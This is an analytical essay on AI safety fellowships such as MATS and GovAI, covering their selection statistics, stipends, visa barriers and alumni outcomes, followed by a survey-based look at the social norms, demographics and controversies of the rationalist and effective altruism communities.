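Many people who find AI safety through a website have no research to show an employer and know nobody who could recommend them. A fellowship can give them research to show and someone to recommend them, but the best-known fellowships take place in the same few cities as the jobs. Participants therefore often have to move for a few months with no promise of work at the end.

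The best-funded of these programmes is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the cohort as the programme's largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute. Each fellow works on a research project and normally meets a mentor for at least an hour a week.

The next MATS cohort starts on 19 January 2027 and lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, it pays $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all, and MATS also covers travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. The stipend is 28 per cent higher than the $15,000 MATS offered the summer 2026 fellows for the same number of weeks. Fellows can apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80 per cent of those who apply get one, so an offer of three months in Berkeley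 can easily turn into a year away from home.

For policy research, the nearest equivalent is the seasonal fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Fellows spend three months on a supervised project of their choice, with seminars and time to meet people in the field. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to central London in April 2025 and ran its first Washington fellowship that October. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 81 fellows for the year, though the director's introduction gives 74. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, or about 220 for each fellow. An individual's chances were probably somewhat better, because some people probably applied to more than one round and the total may include applications to GovAI's other programmes.

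*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes, lists LASR Labs as taking 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA, the technical training course, about 30. It lists MATS at 60, half the size of its latest cohort, so the other two figures may also be out of date. It also includes ERA, in Cambridge, and Anthropic's fellowship for people who want to do safety research.

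Competition has grown quickly. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment written for MATS. The 2025 figure is about 7 per cent excluding people who never finished the application.

### Who gets a place at MATS

The first MATS application form takes a few hours. Applicants name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental work then take tests of research judgement and programming, and the programming test alone takes three to five hours. Those who pass this stage apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. The mentors read the applications, often interview applicants or set them a task, and rank those they want. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS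 uses both rankings to decide its offers.

The fullest figures on this process come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned online analysis that looks like an internal MATS evaluation, partly written by machine. Its authorship is unconfirmed and some of its figures conflict, so all of them are provisional. The section *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers people who applied for summer 2026.

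| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The mentors cut the largest share of applicants, ranking fewer than a quarter of those they received. About 40 per cent of those who reached the scoring stage, where a language model graded their materials, got through.

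Having a referee at an AI safety organisation appears to help applicants. The part titled *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants who had one, against 7.2 per cent of everyone else. This exaggerates the gap, because the second group includes 412 people with no recorded referee, nearly all of whom dropped out early. Without them, the second figure rises to 8.9 per cent. Applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI did worst, at 4.4 per cent.

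People with a referee at Redwood or METR have usually done some AI safety work already, and may just be better at it. Among applicants for experimental work who had reached the mentors, the referee's employer only weakly predicted whom the mentors ranked. If you compared one ranked applicant with one unranked applicant and guessed that the one with an AI safety referee was ranked, tossing a coin if both or neither had one, you would be right about 57 per cent of the time. Three-quarters of all ranked applicants had no such referee, so it isn't a requirement.

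Still, these referees are much easier to find in some places than in others. A programmer in Berkeley can meet a METR researcher over lunch, help with a small project and ask for a reference six months later, while a programmer in Recife has to do the same by messaging strangers. MATS advises applicants to connect with the AI alignment community, and to publish their work partly to build strong references. The selection figures don't include where applicants lived, so I am inferring that living in a hub helps, though I would be surprised if it made no difference.

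Personal acquaintance seems to matter more than a reference. One mentor had already trained 23 of the applicants separately. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, reports that streams ranked 13 of them (57 per cent), compared with 19 per cent of all applicants for experimental work who reached the mentors. Fourteen of the 23 had failed the scoring stage, and streams ranked eight of those. The mentor runs his own selection process, which may explain most of this, and with only 23 people the true rate could be anywhere from about 37 to 74 per cent. He had also watched these people work, and probably learned more from that than he could have from any form. An equally able stranger with the same low score would still not have advanced.

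The application also tests whether people think about AI risk in the expected way. Applicants rank a list of AI risks, and *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that they were scored out of 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference one. MATS has good reason to ask, because it wants people who care about catastrophic risk and not just about a career in AI. But someone who has read LessWrong for two years can probably guess the reference ranking, while an experienced security engineer from outside the community may never have seen the arguments behind it. MATS also forbids applicants to use language models for any written part of the form unless it says otherwise, which is harder on people who write English as a second language and use such tools at work every day.

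None of these measures predicts performance very well. Over three cohorts, the programming test helped to predict who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. Some of that is unavoidable, because nearly everyone who gets in has scored well, so their scores differ little. The whole application explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. When the formal measures are this noisy, a mentor can reasonably give some weight to having met the person.

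People who apply again do better than first-time applicants. In *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants and 6.2 per cent of new ones. The gap doesn't show that reapplying itself helps, because rejected applicants who have learned nothing since may not try again. MATS encourages reapplying and says some people get in after many attempts. Reapplying is much easier for a graduate who can live with his parents and study between rounds than for someone whose savings are running out.

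MATS also selects its mentors. It accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent of those who offered for winter 2026. For an earlier winter cohort, MATS asked advisers to rate would-be mentors out of ten, took those who averaged seven or more, and added some with lower ratings to widen the range of research. Established people in the field therefore help choose the mentors as well as the participants.

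### What alumni do next

The programmes report high success rates, but they don't all count the same thing.

| Programme | Share of alumni | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% | now working in AI alignment, transparency and security (pre-2026 alumni) |
| GovAI | about 60% | in a longer-term AI governance role a year after the fellowship |
| LASR Labs | 90% | have gone on to work in AI safety or security |
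| BlueDot Impact | 25% | in an "impactful role" within six months |

Someone who spent four months on an AI safety contract and then joined a bank could count as a success for LASR Labs but not for GovAI. Thomas-Walters points out that BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates its percentage is based on. GovAI's 60 per cent understates how many alumni stay in AI safety in the broad sense, because most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or different fields, including other kinds of AI safety work.

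Her main complaint is that none of the 17 programmes has published a comparison with people it turned away. Only two give the response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS, one of the more open programmes, reports a response rate of 46 per cent. Of its surveyed alumni, 30 per cent said they would have taken part for no stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field without help.

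Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, so it deliberately picks those with the best prospects. He argued that fellows with a better option, such as a job at METR, would have taken it. He also cited an older survey in which 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Speed is a benefit, but a much smaller one than the placement rate suggests. If 90 of 120 fellows join the field, and all 90 would have joined a year later anyway, the programme has added 90 years of work but no extra people to the field.

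Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be almost equally able. She cites ratings of 60 junior researchers that moved up or down by well over a point out of ten when a senior researcher revisited them. Small differences between applicants' scores are therefore weak evidence of differences in ability.

The 63 people on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 are already a suitable comparison group. With only one cohort, if about 70 per cent of both groups ended up in the field, the margin of error on the difference would be around 14 percentage points either way, so several programmes or cohorts would have to pool their figures to get more than a rough answer. Kidd objects to experiments because the field has only a few years and shouldn't give top mentors slightly weaker fellows. That objection applies to choosing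 fellows by lottery, but not to checking what people on last year's waiting list are doing now.

There may also be too few jobs for everyone the programmes train. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. At its recent growth rate, the field would add only 200 to 300 full-time jobs in a year. Some fellows do two programmes, and jobs also open up when people leave. But even if there were three times as many openings, more than half of the fellows would have to go elsewhere or wait.

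In that kind of market, what a fellowship adds to a CV matters a great deal. In a 2025 opt-in survey, summarised in the unsigned analysis, MATS alumni were asked how the programme had helped them. They most often mentioned improved research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). People who needed a good referee to get into MATS leave with a better one, while those who narrowly missed a place compete for the same jobs without that reference.

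### Courses and research from home

Online programmes remove the cost of moving. BlueDot's courses can admit a nurse in Nairobi or a civil servant in Warsaw who couldn't leave home for three months. SPAR matches people with mentors for part-time remote research. GovAI also has a 12-week, part-time remote policy course, which 16 people completed in 2025.

Many people use the remote programmes to get into the residential ones. MATS recommends SPAR to applicants who need research experience. A SPAR mentor can also become a referee, which makes the programme one of the few ways to find a well-connected referee without living near one. But its places have become harder to get.

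The effect of a course is even harder to measure than that of a fellowship. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take it because they are already interested, so nobody can know which of their later steps resulted from it. An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, a research programme that began in 2018, reached much the same conclusion about its alumni.

A course with a low placement rate could still bring more new people into the field than a fellowship with a high one. Suppose 1,000 people finish a course and 250 get relevant jobs, but 200 of them would have done so anyway. The course has added 50 people. If a fellowship places 90 of its 120 fellows, and 60 of those would have found relevant jobs without it, it has added 30. These numbers are invented, but they show why BlueDot's 25 per cent and MATS's 75 per cent aren't enough to tell which programme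 does more for the field.

Residential programmes argue that much of their benefit comes from being there. MATS strongly encourages people to attend in person because so much of the experience is daily contact with other fellows and nearby researchers. Mentors largely decide whether someone can take part remotely, and many are open to it, especially for people with family obligations. The applicants who most need a remote place therefore also have to persuade a mentor.

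### Visas

About half of MATS fellows are international, and most fellows go to Berkeley. MATS arranges US J-1 exchange visitor visas for participants who aren't American, and J-1 holders have to take part full-time. MATS allows exceptionally strong candidates with other serious commitments to take part for 20 hours a week. An American with a small child can ask to do this in Berkeley, but a Brazilian in the same position can ask to do it only from Britain or from home.

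MATS says that people who have trouble getting an American visa can probably take part from its London office instead, but it offers no visa support for London. London therefore works well for a British citizen, or for an Indian student whose British visa already allows this kind of work, but much less well for an Indian living in India. Her realistic alternative is to work remotely from home, if her mentor agrees.

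Offers for the winter 2027 programme go out in early to mid-November, and the programme begins on 19 January. Applicants from abroad therefore have nine to eleven weeks, including Christmas, to get a visa and arrange leave from their jobs, while those who already live in Berkeley only need to arrange leave.

### Two offers from Berkeley

Two hypothetical applicants get an offer from MATS on the winter 2027 terms. One is a 23-year-old computer science graduate in Bengaluru who earns the equivalent of $1,000 a month. The other is a software engineer in Manchester with a salary of £60,000 and two children at school. Their salaries and the costs below are assumptions.

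The graduate does very well financially. Her $19,200 stipend equals 19 months of her current pay before tax, and she has few expenses because MATS pays for her flight, her housing and most of her weekday meals. She doesn't have to pay Berkeley rents until the programme and any extension are over. Her main worry is the visa. If the consulate refuses it, she can't easily switch to London and would do the research from her bedroom in Bengaluru. She would still have the stipend and the mentor, but she wouldn't meet the hundred or so other people who might have told her about a job.

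The engineer also needs a J-1, but lost pay and time away from her family are bigger problems. Twelve weeks of unpaid leave cost her about £13,800 in salary, and the stipend is worth about £14,800 at $1.30 to the pound. If her husband needs an extra £150 a week of childcare while she is away, and she flies home once for £700, she finishes about £1,500 worse off before tax. A family on that salary could probably manage this, but she may not accept three months away from her children, followed by an extension that could last a year.

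London would suit her much better, because she needs no visa there, MATS would house her during the week, and she could take the train home on Fridays. A half-time remote place alongside half of her present job would be better still. She would get about £7,400 from the place and £6,900 from her employer, which would leave her roughly £500 ahead, with no extra childcare. But her mentor would have to agree to remote work, and MATS would have to judge her strong enough for a half-time place, whereas the graduate can just accept the standard offer.

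Her employer might also refuse the leave. If she resigns and spends six months looking for an AI safety job, she loses £30,000 in pay, while six months without work would cost the graduate $6,000. A flat stipend that looks generous to a 23-year-old does little to cover that risk for a 40-year-old. MATS does not list childcare among its benefits. Adding it, or guaranteeing parents a few months' pay after the programme, might do more to attract experienced people than raising everyone's stipend again.

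### Researchers and everyone else

Even experienced people who can move may find few programmes that suit their skills. Critics inside the field complain that nearly all the programmes train researchers, when organisations also need people to manage staff, run offices, talk to ministers and explain the subject to the public. One count in 2025 found more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. Żurek's review also found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operators, field-builders and grant-makers.

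The critics think this also distorts who gets the other jobs. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 research places, and skill at research is unrelated to skill at management. The 50 best researchers will include only two or three of the 50 best managers. The other 47 or so will be rejected, and many will conclude that the field has no use for them. When an AI safety organisation later needs a manager, it looks among the people it knows, most of whom came in as researchers. A former fellow can also show commitment to the cause more easily than a manager from a technology company can.

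Research skill and management skill are probably somewhat related, so the real loss is smaller than in this example. People who hire for the field also dispute that outsiders would make better managers. Some would rather promote a researcher, because they can teach a technical person to manage but can't easily teach a manager enough about the research to decide which project to drop. This is a good reason to choose a researcher to head a research team, but a weak reason to choose one to run the payroll or answer journalists' calls.

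Beginners in these jobs can also do more damage than new researchers, whose failed projects waste a few afternoons of a mentor's time. If an operations trainee misses a visa deadline, a colleague may have to leave the country. Organisations are therefore reluctant to take on such trainees, which leaves people with no way to get the experience that employers ask for.

The larger programmes have started to respond. MATS's *Autumn 2026* announced its first track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building, and the track is open again for winter 2027. GovAI reports rising demand for staff in operations, communications and programme management. In 2026 it added an Applied Track to its London summer fellowship, where fellows spend three months on a project other than traditional research and attend the same kind of seminars as the researchers.

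GovAI wants Applied Track applicants who already have experience in fields such as events, fundraising or policy. The track should help the manager from the technology company, who can learn about AI governance and meet employers in one summer. It doesn't help a 22-year-old who would make a good operations manager but has never run anything. The track takes place in GovAI's office, so a charity manager in Leeds with children at school would have to solve the same problem as the engineer in Manchester before she could join.

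## Social norms in the hubs and whom they attract or put off

A research fellow who spends twelve weeks in Berkeley also joins a social scene. Her colleagues may quote odds over dinner, argue with each other in long public posts, share houses and date people they work with. Some newcomers feel at home within a day, while others leave when their project ends. But the scene is smaller than its reputation suggests. Even among people committed enough to answer the 2024 LessWrong census, 65 per cent didn't attend meetups, so most of them know these customs mainly from reading about them.

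### Arguing in writing

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, people make serious arguments in posts that can run to several thousand words. Writers often say how confident they are, and strangers then look for mistakes. Contradicting a senior researcher in public is normal and can earn a newcomer respect. Much AI safety research appears on these sites first. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities.

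The forums are small enough for a regular writer to become well known. CEA counted about 4,500 logged-in users a month on the EA Forum in the year to September 2023, and 13,700 over the year. Readers vote on each post, and the votes a writer receives add up to a public score called karma. Votes from people with a lot of karma count for more, so established members have more influence over what scores well. Of the 207 people who reported their LessWrong karma in 2024, half had 89 points or fewer and five had more than 10,000.

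A student in Warsaw with no contacts can get noticed by employers in Berkeley by writing three good posts, which would be much harder to do in medicine or law. But this route suits people who write English quickly and have free evenings. It also leaves out anyone whose employer won't let them discuss their work, such as a security engineer who has spent ten years testing banks' security.

Much of the communities' private vocabulary comes from Yudkowsky's early essays, which readers call the Sequences. To "update" is to change your mind in proportion to new evidence. "Noticing confusion" means paying attention when a fact doesn't fit your picture of the world, instead of explaining it away. "Goal-factoring", which CFAR teaches, means listing the purposes behind something you do and asking whether there is a better way to achieve them. Other references come from *Harry Potter and the Methods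 of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction, through which 22 per cent of the 2024 respondents found LessWrong.

Regulars know less of this material than a newcomer may fear. Of respondents to a 2024 survey, 41 per cent had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, but about one in ten had never looked at them. Nearly half were not at all comfortable with goal-factoring.

Putting probabilities on beliefs can earn someone a reputation. Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly forecasting contest with the website Metaculus, and the blog's *Open Thread 419* announced that Peter Wildeford had won out of 2,975 entrants. Wildeford helps to lead Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Scott Alexander added that he often relies on Wildeford's blog for his opinions on geopolitics. Anyone can enter the contest, and a good forecasting record can bring the kind of deference that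 a professor gets elsewhere.

A number can also make a guess sound better founded than it is. The 2024 census asked how many interconnected rail stations Tokyo has, and how likely each respondent was to be within 10 per cent of the right answer. Respondents gave themselves about a 20 per cent chance on average, but none of the roughly 240 got that close. The organiser blamed a badly chosen question, and a single question is a poor test of anyone's judgement. Still, a newcomer who hears a colleague say "I'm at 70 per cent" can't tell whether the colleague has a track record to support the number.

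These habits are strong wherever people read the same websites. In person, they are probably strongest in Berkeley, where effective altruists and rationalists overlap more than in any other city. Members who work on policy in London or Washington spend much of their time with officials who have never heard of the Sequences, and presumably adopt their way of speaking.

### Houses, food and relationships

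Shared houses are mainly a Bay Area custom. A typical one has three to five rationalists in their twenties or early thirties, in Berkeley or neighbouring Oakland. Even there, the custom isn't universal. In a LessWrong discussion, one Bay Area resident who knew many rationalists had never come across it, which surprised another whose friends mostly lived that way. Only 19 per cent of census respondents lived with roommates of any kind in 2024, compared with 28.5 per cent in *2014 Survey Results*, probably because readers have got older.

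These houses are part of a wider Bay Area tradition that rationalists didn't start. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* traces many of the area's households to Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert, whose visitors wanted to live like that all year. Some house charters take principles from the festival, including "do-ocracy", the idea that a resident who wants something changed should change it herself. Housemates often run the place with Slack and other office software, as a start-up would. A newcomer from Leeds may well blame LessWrong for customs that she would also have found in a group house of musicians in California.

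Work and friendship mix at Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings in Berkeley. In *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, offered it for conferences, retreats and parties. Projects that Lightcone thinks are good for the world could get large discounts. In the 2024 census, 13 per cent of respondents had found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community, and 9 per cent had been in a relationship with someone they met through it. Both figures are probably higher in Berkeley.

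Polyamory, or having more than one romantic relationship with everyone's knowledge and consent, is a minority practice even among rationalists. The share of census respondents who preferred it rose from 15 per cent in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2024, but only 5 to 6 per cent had more than one partner in either year. The census has no figures by city, but in Berkeley a few linked households can easily make up most of a person's social circle, and that person might reasonably conclude that everyone in the community is polyamorous.

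Serving vegan food is a custom in effective altruism that comes from concern for farmed animals, and the movement's main conferences serve only vegan meals. In the 2024 EA Survey, 25.5 per cent of respondents were vegan and 20.3 per cent vegetarian, while a quarter ate everything. The share of vegans has grown since 2019. Rationalists eat much more like other people. In 2014, only 2.1 per cent of respondents to LessWrong's survey were vegan and 56 per cent were omnivores.

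### AI safety as a culture

Some of these habits also determine what the AI safety community counts as knowledge, according to *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a qualitative study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. Sociologists of science use "epistemic culture" to mean the shared ways a group produces and judges knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community" with clear shared values and methods. They describe how this community maintains itself at four sites.

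The first site covers web forums and careers advice, which help people find each other and learn what the community thinks is worth working on. The second is AI forecasting. A forecast that powerful AI may arrive within ten years gives a student a reason to change her plans this year. The third is safety research, much of which circulates on the same forums and supplies the arguments for the next round of recruits. The fourth is prize competitions, which pay outsiders to work on questions the community has already chosen.

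The study opens with an imagined computer science student at an American university. She joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models, and then realises that the community that shaped these decisions is also influencing politicians and the press. Her route is believable and closely resembles that of the Manchester physics student who went from a blog to a company's safety team. A study that starts from people who stayed can explain how the culture keeps them, but it can't measure how many others left after reading a few forum posts.

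The claim that these communities have merged fits less well with how people describe themselves. In the 2024 LessWrong census, only 26 per cent of respondents called themselves members of effective altruism without qualification, and 24 per cent said the same of the AI alignment community. Nearly half said they were not part of the alignment community. Ahmed and colleagues could still be right about shared methods, since people can reason in the same way without identifying with the same community.

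Ahmed studies the community as a critic. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast about the journal issue that contained the study, lists her as a fellow at the Center on Race and Digital Justice in Los Angeles. Other papers in the issue challenged the promise of utopia through AI and the case for robot rights. The notes to another podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarise her view more bluntly, describing a community sustained by urgency that it keeps reproducing, much of which is rooted in American hostility to China.

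When somebody posted the study's introduction on LessWrong, a reader complained that the blocks of text were too long and that he couldn't find the main takeaway. The introduction was ordinary for an academic journal, but writers on LessWrong are expected to put the conclusion near the top. A sociologist who wanted to be read there would first have to learn to do that.

### Who belongs

The two surveys show how the membership has changed over ten years. The White figures for LessWrong leave out Hispanic Whites.

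| | EA 2014 | EA 2024 | LessWrong 2014 | LessWrong 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75.9% | 68.8% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Women | 22.5% | 26.3% | 11.6% | 11.7% |
| White | 83.4% (2018) | 75.0% | 86.1% | 77.9% |
| Median age | 25 | 31 | 26 | 31 |

Effective altruism became less male until about 2018, and its gender balance has hardly changed since. Women made up about 12 per cent of LessWrong survey respondents in both 2014 and 2024, but the share who were cisgender women fell from 10.0 to 6.6 per cent of respondents, while the share who were transgender women rose from 1.6 to 5.1 per cent. The size of this change is uncertain because the 2024 figures are based on 18 cisgender and 14 transgender women.

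Both communities have become more racially mixed. In the 2024 EA Survey, 75 per cent of respondents were White and 10.3 per cent were Asian, the next largest group. This makes the movement a little more diverse than England and Wales and much less diverse than the United States. The comparison is rough, because the survey's default categories come from American usage and may mean little to a respondent in Brazil.

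The median age has risen by five or six years since 2014. It would have risen by ten if nobody had joined or left, so younger recruits have offset about half of the ageing. In 2024, 83 per cent of LessWrong respondents had no children, although half were over 30. Having so few parents makes late discussions and shared houses easier to sustain, but a parent who attends a Berkeley dinner may be the only one there.

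In 2024, 70 per cent of EA survey respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9 per cent in the centre and 4.5 per cent on the right. The share on the left, excluding the centre-left, fell by more than a quarter between 2022 and 2024, and one reader guessed that leftists had quit over the movement's scandals. The survey team checked this by tracking individual respondents. People on the left were only slightly more likely than those on the centre-left to stop responding (77 per cent against 73), and 27 per cent of those on the left who did respond again had moved to the centre-left.

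People to the right of centre dropped out of the survey most often, at about 85 per cent. Only 79 of them had answered in 2022, so the difference could be partly due to chance. It could also mean that conservatives find the atmosphere uncomfortable, or that they are less inclined to fill in another survey.

### What the recruiting pool explains

Effective altruism recruits heavily among people who studied computing or philosophy, and both subjects are mostly male. In the United States, women receive a little over a fifth of bachelor's degrees in computer science and roughly a third of doctorates in philosophy. A movement that drew half its members from each group, without favouring either sex, would be about 27 per cent female, close to the actual figure of 26.3 per cent. The match is partly luck, since members studied a wider range of subjects, but the movement's sex ratio isn't surprising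 given where it recruits.

Choice of subject, however, does not fully explain the shortage of women on LessWrong. About 58 per cent of respondents to its 2024 census worked or studied in computing. If women made up the same share of this group as of computer science graduates, and a third of the other respondents, about 27 per cent of all respondents would be women. The actual share was less than half that. Something else must therefore reduce the number of women who read the site, stay on it or answer its census.

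The movement's racial makeup and politics are harder to compare with those of its recruiting pool, because the surveys cover many countries. American philosophy departments are overwhelmingly White, whereas computer science has large numbers of Asian students. Young graduates in rich countries lean left, which probably accounts for much of the movement's politics but can't account for its veganism. Recruiting from computer science doesn't explain the veganism either, since only 2 per cent of LessWrong respondents were vegan. Either concern for animals brings vegans into effective altruism, or the movement persuades people to become vegan after they join. Surveys that record only current diet can't distinguish the two.

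Comparing the sex ratio of a community with that of its members' field also doesn't settle whether the community's norms put women off, because the norms of computer science departments may do so too. A community that recruits from such a department and adopts its norms could have the same sex ratio even if those norms deter women.

The regional figures are evidence against Bay Area customs being the main reason women stay out of the movement. Rethink Priorities found about twice as many men as women and others combined in every broad region, including places where few members have encountered group houses. If Berkeley's customs mattered most, the imbalance should be clearly worse in the US. They may still matter a lot in Berkeley itself, where the sample is too small to tell, or put off people in other countries who read about them online.

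Among people now in the movement, women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of earlier ones. This could be because the movement has become better at recruiting women, or because women leave faster than men. If 30 per cent of recruits had been women every year since 2010, and women had left slightly faster than men, the older groups would still contain a smaller share of women than the newer ones. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not show that the movement has become more welcoming or that it drives women out.

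### What people say put them off

Members often complain that the communities are too narrow. Asked in the 2024 LessWrong census for the worst thing about the site, respondents mentioned insularity, too much material about AI, its reputation and its focus on the Bay Area. (The organiser used a language model to sort the answers, so the ranking of complaints is rough.) A third of respondents rated their likelihood of recommending the site to a friend or colleague at 4 or less out of 10. Many of them had read it for years, so they evidently thought it suited them but not their friends.

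Some people who stay behind are annoyed when others move to the hubs. In the 2023 census, one person answered "the founder not moving to Berkeley" when asked what would keep them coming back to a local rationality class.

At the end of 2023, Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists why they were dissatisfied with the community. About a fifth of those who gave reasons called problems with diversity and inclusion very important, roughly as many as named the leadership, the scandals or the choice of causes. People who had already left in disgust would probably have given different reasons.

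Some newcomers worry about money. One reader of the 2024 EA Survey asked for questions on income, because the movement tells people to take unusual jobs, give away large sums and accept risks, and this advice may assume savings that many don't have. A pledge to give away a tenth of your income is harder to keep if you also send part of your pay to your parents. The survey team agreed that questions on income would be interesting.

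Others object to the way members talk about doing good. In a comment on Transformer, a publication about AI, a lawyer wrote that the field's usual explanations of how work makes a difference appeal to a specific mindset. The lawyer's example was a funder who wants a certain number of people to move into full-time AI safety work. Someone trained to care whether a law is properly enforced may find such a target irrelevant, even if they agree that AI is dangerous.

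American and British members are on average about half a point less satisfied with the community than members elsewhere in Europe, partly because they have been involved for longer. The two countries also had the lowest averages in the previous survey. But Rethink Priorities found that Chicago had the highest average of any hub, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to American customs.

These averages leave out people who have left the community, and including them could change the results by as much as the whole gap between the US and Europe. For example, if a hundred American members rated the community 6.9 on average and ten former members would have given it 4, including those ten would lower the average to about 6.6, a drop half as large as the gap. If more unhappy people have left in one region than in the other, the true order of the two regions could be different.

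### The harassment reports

In February 2023 *TIME* magazine published accounts from seven women connected with effective altruism, who alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. One said men at informal gatherings had tried three times in a year to persuade her to join polyamorous relationships, and had treated her preference for monogamy as less rational. Another said an influential man had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview and stay in his home, where he made a sexual remark to her.

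CEA's community health team, which deals with complaints, replied that it already knew of several of the cases and had barred some of the accused from its events. Later that month, a trustee of the British charity that then housed CEA said he was the man in the second account. He apologised and resigned. The CEA employee who had received the original complaint acknowledged mistakes in handling it, and the charity commissioned an outside investigation.

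The following month *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported allegations by eight women about the Bay Area's rationalist and AI safety circles. The women described widespread sexual misconduct and said that people had often played down their complaints. In 2018 CFAR had publicly admitted mishandling complaints about a man active in its circles, and had barred him from its events. In response to the press reports, some community members pointed out that organisers had expelled several of the accused years earlier. Others objected that the coverage treated polyamory between consenting adults as a kind of abuse.

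Neither article could establish whether harassment is more common in these communities than in places such as university departments or technology companies. Fifteen women's accounts are evidence about what happened to them and how organisations responded. Comparing rates would require a survey of these communities that included women who had left, and a similar survey elsewhere.

The overlap between work and private life makes it riskier to report misconduct, however common misconduct is. Suppose a 24-year-old research fellow rents a room from a man who advises a grant-maker, and her mentor is dating one of her housemates. If the landlord makes advances and she reports him, she could lose her home, her next grant and half of her friends. At an ordinary company, she could complain to the personnel department without risking her home. She would face the same problem if everyone in the house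 were monogamous, so depending on the same people for housing, work and friendship probably matters more than polyamory itself. If her visa also depended on the programme, reporting him would be even riskier.

Women made up 29.3 per cent of EA survey respondents in 2022, before the press reports, and 26.3 per cent in 2024, after them. The fall is a little larger than chance would usually produce. More readers of Astral Codex Ten, who are mostly men, took the later survey, but leaving them out of both years would probably only shrink the fall to about two and a half points. Women may have left because of the reports, or for the same reasons as the men who left in those two years, including the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The survey can't separate these explanations.

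### Disputes over race and invited speakers

A habit of open argument causes trouble when the subject is race, as Bostrom's 1996 email did both in the movement and at the university. CEA condemned the email and said effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally. On the EA Forum, some members thought Bostrom's apology had avoided the main point, while others thought CEA had joined in a public shaming.

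Rationalists had long been familiar with the subject. The 2014 LessWrong survey asked people to rate their agreement with "human biodiversity", a label supporters use for the claim that racial groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. The average was 2.9 out of 5, and at least a quarter of those who answered gave 4 or 5. Only 12 of the survey's 1,503 respondents were Black. These figures don't show whether such discussions kept Black readers away, but it isn't hard to see why someone would prefer a website where people didn't debate her intelligence.

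In 2020 the effective altruism group in Munich cancelled an online talk by Robin Hanson, the economist who helped start Overcoming Bias, because of old blog posts about rape that many people found offensive. Supporters of the decision said a local group may choose its guests and has to consider who will stop coming. Opponents feared that members would hide unpopular opinions, which would undermine a movement that depends on people pointing out its mistakes.

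In June 2024 the *Guardian* reported that Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lighthaven, had hosted several speakers with links to eugenics or to claims of racial differences in intelligence. The organisers said they had invited people whose work they found interesting and did not endorse everything their guests believed. One attendee who had otherwise enjoyed the event wrote on the EA Forum that the number of such people there was disturbing.

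Both sides in these disputes want to keep people who might otherwise leave. If organisers ban controversial speakers, they may lose a programmer who came because nobody would tell him what he was allowed to say, and if they don't, they may lose a Black economist who could easily go to another conference. The second loss is harder for them to notice because people who never come don't usually explain why in public.

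### Whom the same customs attract

Some people find it a relief to be among people who say exactly what they mean. Explicit rules, such as asking before giving criticism or stating how confident you are, help people who find hints and small talk difficult. In the 2014 LessWrong survey, 6.5 per cent of respondents had a formal diagnosis of autism and another 11.2 per cent had diagnosed themselves, compared with the usual estimate of about 2 per cent for American adults. The share with a diagnosis may also be high because many respondents worked in computing or came from families that could afford a specialist.

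Three in ten respondents to the 2024 census described themselves as something other than heterosexual, and transgender women were far more common than in the general population. A community used to arguing about many subjects may be less likely to be shocked by people's private lives. Part of the difference may again come from the recruiting pool, since students at elite American universities are also less likely than average to call themselves heterosexual.

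Forums also let people without credentials be heard. Twenty-eight per cent of the 2024 respondents had no degree, although some of these were still students. An unknown 19-year-old can correct a professor on LessWrong and win the argument, but would struggle to get a meeting with one at most universities. The same informality puts off some professionals, who want the qualifications they spent years earning to count.

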